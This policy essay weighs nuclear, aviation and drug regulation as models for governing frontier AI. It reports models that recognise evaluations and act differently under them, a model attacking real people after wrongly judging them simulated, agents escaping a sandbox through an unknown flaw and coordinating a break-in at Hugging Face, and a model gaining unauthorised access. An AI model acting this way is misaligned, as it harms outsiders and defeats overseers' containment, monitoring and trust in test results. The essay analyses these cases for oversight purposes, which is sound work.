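The medical precedent already works for AI where developers accept a narrow use. The FDA has authorised more than a thousand medical devices that use AI, most of them for reading scans. Reviewers can compare such a device's answers with radiologists' answers because everyone agrees on what the device is for.

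### Tests that the product can recognise

An engine doesn't run differently because it is on a test stand, but Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the pattern of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. They passed for years, until researchers measured the exhaust during ordinary driving.

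Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, whereas AI models have become able to recognise tests as a by-product of becoming more capable. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that one model often considered that it might be under evaluation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the results only if it changes what the model does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure this in Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of audit transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little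 or nothing about whether the choices got better or worse, or by how much.

Suppose that a model gives no harmful answers in 3,000 independent trials, so the zero-failure bound is one in 1,000. If the model behaved well in 43% of the trials because it suspected a test, those trials are worthless. The remaining 1,710 give a bound of one in 570, which is a tolerable increase. If the model suspected a test in 95% of the trials, only 150 would remain and the bound would be one in 50. Even these bounds are optimistic, because they assume that testers can identify the worthless trials and that the others resemble real use.

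A model may also behave worse when it suspects a test. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software or services that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the evaluation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Testers therefore can't simply assume that a model behaves better in a test than in real use and correct for the difference, because it may behave worse.

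### What happened at Hugging Face

In the same month, OpenAI lost control of agents it was testing for their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced the agents' safeguards so that the test would show everything they could do. The company relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them, and the environment's one opening was an internal service for downloading approved software.

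Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the agents found an unknown flaw in the download service, used it to break into other OpenAI systems and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had inferred might hold material related to the test. Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

Heidy Khlaaf, who used to audit systems in nuclear plants, told Booth that an environment connected to a download service was never truly sealed. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect critical systems from the internet. OpenAI could have done the same, so the nuclear precedent partly applies. But testing an agent offline, though safer, shows less about how it will behave once customers give it internet access.

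Containment is also easier for a reactor than for an AI agent. Engineers can calculate the heat and pressure a containment building must withstand, and molten fuel can't look for weak points in the concrete. A barrier around an agent must withstand escape attempts that become more skilful with each generation of models, including attempts its designers never thought of. The breach used a previously unknown flaw, so it could have appeared in a fault tree only under a vague heading such as "unknown flaw", and nobody could have counted how often such flaws let an agent out.

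The agents didn't act independently either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board OpenAI had not sanctioned, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. If each agent had decided separately, with a 1% chance of joining, about twelve would have taken part, and 700 would have been practically impossible. On a shared board, all the agents can see what one discovers. Treating the agents as 1,200 separate trials would repeat the mistake reactor analysts make when they overlook a common-cause failure.

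The breach met one condition that makes the older industries' evidence useful, which is that the harm was small enough for people to learn from it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published its findings on the same day in August as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An employee had told Booth that OpenAI didn't monitor models under evaluation by default. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that by November the company was monitoring most uses of its models, including every internal use involving tools. This is roughly how airlines learn from a failure that kills nobody. However, METR's team of two staff members and an outside contractor lacked American crash investigators' power to subpoena evidence.

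### What a trial of an AI model would be

People in a drug trial agree to take part after being told the risks. The staff of Hugging Face and the targets of Mythos 5 gave no such consent, and the agents in OpenAI's test were still unreleased. An AI trial can thus endanger outsiders while the model is still in the laboratory. In this respect, AI testing is more like research on dangerous microbes than like a drug trial, and governments regulate that research largely through rules about the laboratory.

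For common harms, an AI company can easily arrange a comparison group by randomly giving some users a new model and leaving the rest with the old one. Suppose one in 1,000 users of the old model is identifiably harmed each month, for example by following bad medical advice. To have a 90% chance of detecting an increase to 1.5 in 1,000, the company would need about 105,000 users in each group. Each group would be seventy times the number of people who usually take a new long-term drug before approval, but a popular chatbot could enrol them within a day. The company would still have to find out what happened to users after they closed the chat, and drug companies spend much of their money on that kind of follow-up.

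Randomisation fails when the harm falls on someone outside the trial. If a criminal in the group with the new model uses it to attack a hospital, the victims may be users of the old model or of neither, so comparing the two groups would miss most of the damage. Vaccine researchers face a milder version of this problem because vaccinating one person also protects the neighbours, so they sometimes randomise whole villages instead of individuals. That wouldn't help much with software that crosses borders in seconds. If a loss of control affected everybody, there would be no comparison group.

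Staged release resembles a phased drug trial because exposure grows as evidence accumulates. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research in contained environments, closely monitored internal deployment, and public release. But a drug trial's phase 1 starts with a low dose in a few people. The first stage of an AI trial has the fewest users but is not necessarily the safest, because testers remove safeguards to learn what the model can do, which may be closer to giving the maximum dose.

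AI and drug development also differ in who decides whether a product can move to the next stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, so its release required stronger safeguards. OpenAI had written the threshold, judged the model against it and chosen the safeguards. A drug company designs its own trials, but it needs FDA approval before it can sell the drug.

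Staged release can also give defenders a head start over attackers, a purpose drug trials don't share. Anthropic first gave its Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. The developer of a heart drug doesn't need to keep it from people who would use it to harm others. For a model that is good at hacking, a few months' head start for defenders may reduce harm more than anything the developer learns from the first users.

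### Institutions without the numbers

A government can adopt the institutions used to regulate nuclear power, aviation and drugs even if it can't get comparable evidence about AI. American regulators licensed reactors for two decades without a numerical safety goal, and drug approval still has no general limit on side effects. Companies in both industries still had to make their case to an outside body that could refuse approval.

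Wasil and colleagues propose a scheme called affirmative safety, in which a regulator sets a numerical threshold for each category of risk and the developer presents evidence that the risk stays below it. Their illustrative thresholds are one in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, and one in 1,000 for an extreme concentration of power. They don't say whether these apply to a year or to a model's lifetime. If the loss-of-control threshold is annual, it is 1,000 times more lenient than Russell's.

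Their list of evidence is more useful than the thresholds, because a regulator could ask for most of the evidence without setting any thresholds. The list covers a model's behaviour, internal workings and training, along with the company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. One proposed test evaluates methods for reading a model's internal state. Someone prepares perhaps 100 models that all behave well in the test, but an unknown number have been trained to disregard instructions when nobody is watching. The developer must identify these from their internals alone. If there are 50 and the developer finds them all, the upper bound on the miss rate is about 6%. That is far higher than one in 100,000, and it applies only to the kinds of deception that somebody knew how to train. Still, it would give a regulator a measured result for a method it might otherwise have to take on trust.

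A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that structured safety documentation "should be required" before developers continue a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that matching the rigour of those in aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. Requiring the documentation before training continues makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, where the damage came before release.

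A safety case can also simply record what everyone already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The makers of an AI model would be under similar pressure to assume that it is safe, with much less service history to support the assumption.

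That is the main reason to want reviewers who don't work for the developer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for such reviews. The first matches the best current practice. At the second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors get more confidential information and rely less on the company's word. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible. Until they are, a reviewer may have to trust the company about some of the facts that matter most, as the FAA did with the 737 MAX.

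Some outside reviewers now work inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first groups, and sets out rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Assessors can see much more this way than they could from outside, but they need the company's continued consent, which an FDA inspector doesn't need.

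*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal by Stein and colleagues that would move some of the work to government. Private auditors would check governance and security under public oversight, while a public body would take a direct part in safety-critical tests of models. This is closer to the practice of the FDA, whose own statisticians reanalyse a company's data. The government would have to compete with AI companies for staff and would struggle to match their salaries.

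The power to withdraw a product transfers very well to AI models that run only on the developer's computers. The developer can switch such a model off for everyone within minutes, whereas recalled pills stay in bathroom cabinets for years. The power does not transfer at all to models whose weights people have downloaded, because no regulator can get the weights back. A government that wants to keep its power to withdraw a dangerous model therefore has to decide whether to allow the release of the weights before they become public, and that decision is the most contested part of the comparison.

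### Objections to the comparison, and some replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI, as a general-purpose technology, to take decades to transform the economy, which would give institutions time to adapt. Governments regulate wiring, appliances and hospitals rather than approving electricity before release, and they argue that AI should likewise be regulated mostly where people use it.

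Regulating AI by its uses, as with electricity, works when the use causes the harm. But governments license nuclear power stations because a reactor can hurt people who don't use its electricity. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were not part of any application that a hospital or bank regulator could have inspected. If a developer's laboratory can cause the harm, there is a case for regulating the laboratory, even if AI otherwise resembles electricity.

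Kapoor and Narayanan's later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), is about misuse and argues against restricting what companies may release. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. Drug approval meets only the first criterion. It restricts sales in advance, but it makes a company answer for its own product, and Congress created it by ordinary legislation. An AI licensing law would be similar where the model itself causes the harm. Where a criminal misuses the model, the law would also meet the second criterion, because the developer isn't directly responsible for the harm, and their objection is stronger.

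They also point out that nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to make and easy to control, while the methods for building AI are widely known and rivals catch up within months. Koonin adds that inspectors can't tell from outside whether a data centre is training a dangerous model or forecasting the weather. These are good arguments against expecting a treaty to slow the spread of AI as the nuclear treaties slowed the spread of bombs. They apply less to reactor licensing, which has never depended on preventing other countries from building reactors. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, similarly found strong criticism of an international atomic agency for AI, but described the smaller literature on domestic safety rules as "quite optimistic".

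Critics can reply that the domestic precedents protect people because the dangerous product is usually nearby. An unapproved drug in another country doesn't poison Americans who never take it, but a criminal anywhere can attack an American hospital with a model that no American regulator has seen. Koonin therefore thinks that domestic oversight can create accountability but can't constrain AI development worldwide, and that slowing only Western companies would give the lead to governments with worse values. This seriously limits what an FDA for AI could achieve against misuse. It is a weaker objection to rules about accidents in a developer's own systems, since those rules would reduce the risk from American laboratories whatever happens elsewhere.

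Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest mainly in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. For cyberattacks, that includes paying people to find flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences. For biological attacks, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures work against any attacker, with or without AI, and they keep working after a dangerous model leaks. Helen Toner similarly argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming laptop in a couple of years, so the time before a capability spreads is best used to build defences.

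Advocates of approval can accept nearly all of this. Nuclear regulators require emergency plans in addition to measures that prevent core damage, not as a replacement for them. Resilience is also a poor answer to any harm from which society can't recover. Kapoor and Narayanan, in turn, accept that evaluation before release, done well, could give defenders more time, and they describe auditing and transparency as common ground. Koonin opposes approval before release but would require leading American developers to keep records of their safety tests and incidents and to open them to a government body.

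David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects to the motives of the people asking for rules. Axios reported in December 2026 that he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. A costly licence can protect established companies from newcomers that can't afford it. The charge is plausible for any rule that a leading company drafts for its own industry, and the 737 MAX showed how much a manufacturer can influence its own certification.

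The risk of regulatory capture doesn't mean that companies should be left without rules. Lobbying can weaken a law as easily as it can turn one into a barrier to competitors, and a company that sets its own standards has no regulator to capture. In *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, Etzioni (2026) recounts a debate in which he and Tegmark, who disagree about much else, agreed that companies can't be relied on to regulate themselves and that an AI system should have no more access than its task requires. A rule that applied only above a high threshold of computing power would spare most newcomers, though not those trying to compete at the frontier.

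Etzioni, a computer scientist, and Tegmark disagree about whether the OpenAI breakout was a case of rogue AI or human error. Regulation has a role either way, but the answer affects how worried people should be about later models. If the Hugging Face breach came from careless isolation, improvements in training and equipment like those that followed Three Mile Island should help a lot. If it came from agents pursuing a goal past every barrier they met, better procedures may work for this generation of models but fail for the next.

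### Rules written after accidents

Much of the regulation of reactors, aircraft and medicines came after disasters. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people aboard, and two years later Congress created the agency that became the FAA. Poisoned medicine and thalidomide had similar effects on drug regulation, as did Three Mile Island on nuclear regulation.

Advocates of early rules for AI think it is too dangerous to repeat this pattern of regulating only after accidents. After a plane crash, regulators can ground the rest of the fleet while investigators look for the cause, but a loss of control over AI might be impossible to correct. AI also changes faster than the older technologies did, so a law passed a decade after an accident would apply to models that nobody used any more.

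Rules written before any accident may guard against the wrong one. Before Three Mile Island, reactor regulators concentrated on large pipe breaks. Similarly, AI rules written in 2020 might well have focused on biased classifiers and left out agents sharing stolen access on a message board.

Regulators can learn about real failures from near misses, without anyone dying. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach, and all 92 people aboard died. In 1976 the government set up a confidential system for reporting such mistakes. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and shares the lessons with every airline.

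Like the airlines in 1974, AI companies can choose whether to tell each other about incidents. An OpenAI employee told Booth that incidents related to the Hugging Face breach had been happening inside the company for a while. Anthropic discovered that an internal copy of Mythos had gained unauthorised access when one of its researchers received an email from it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require reports only of incidents that risk mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the breach. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said that the version the legislature originally passed would have required OpenAI to disclose it.
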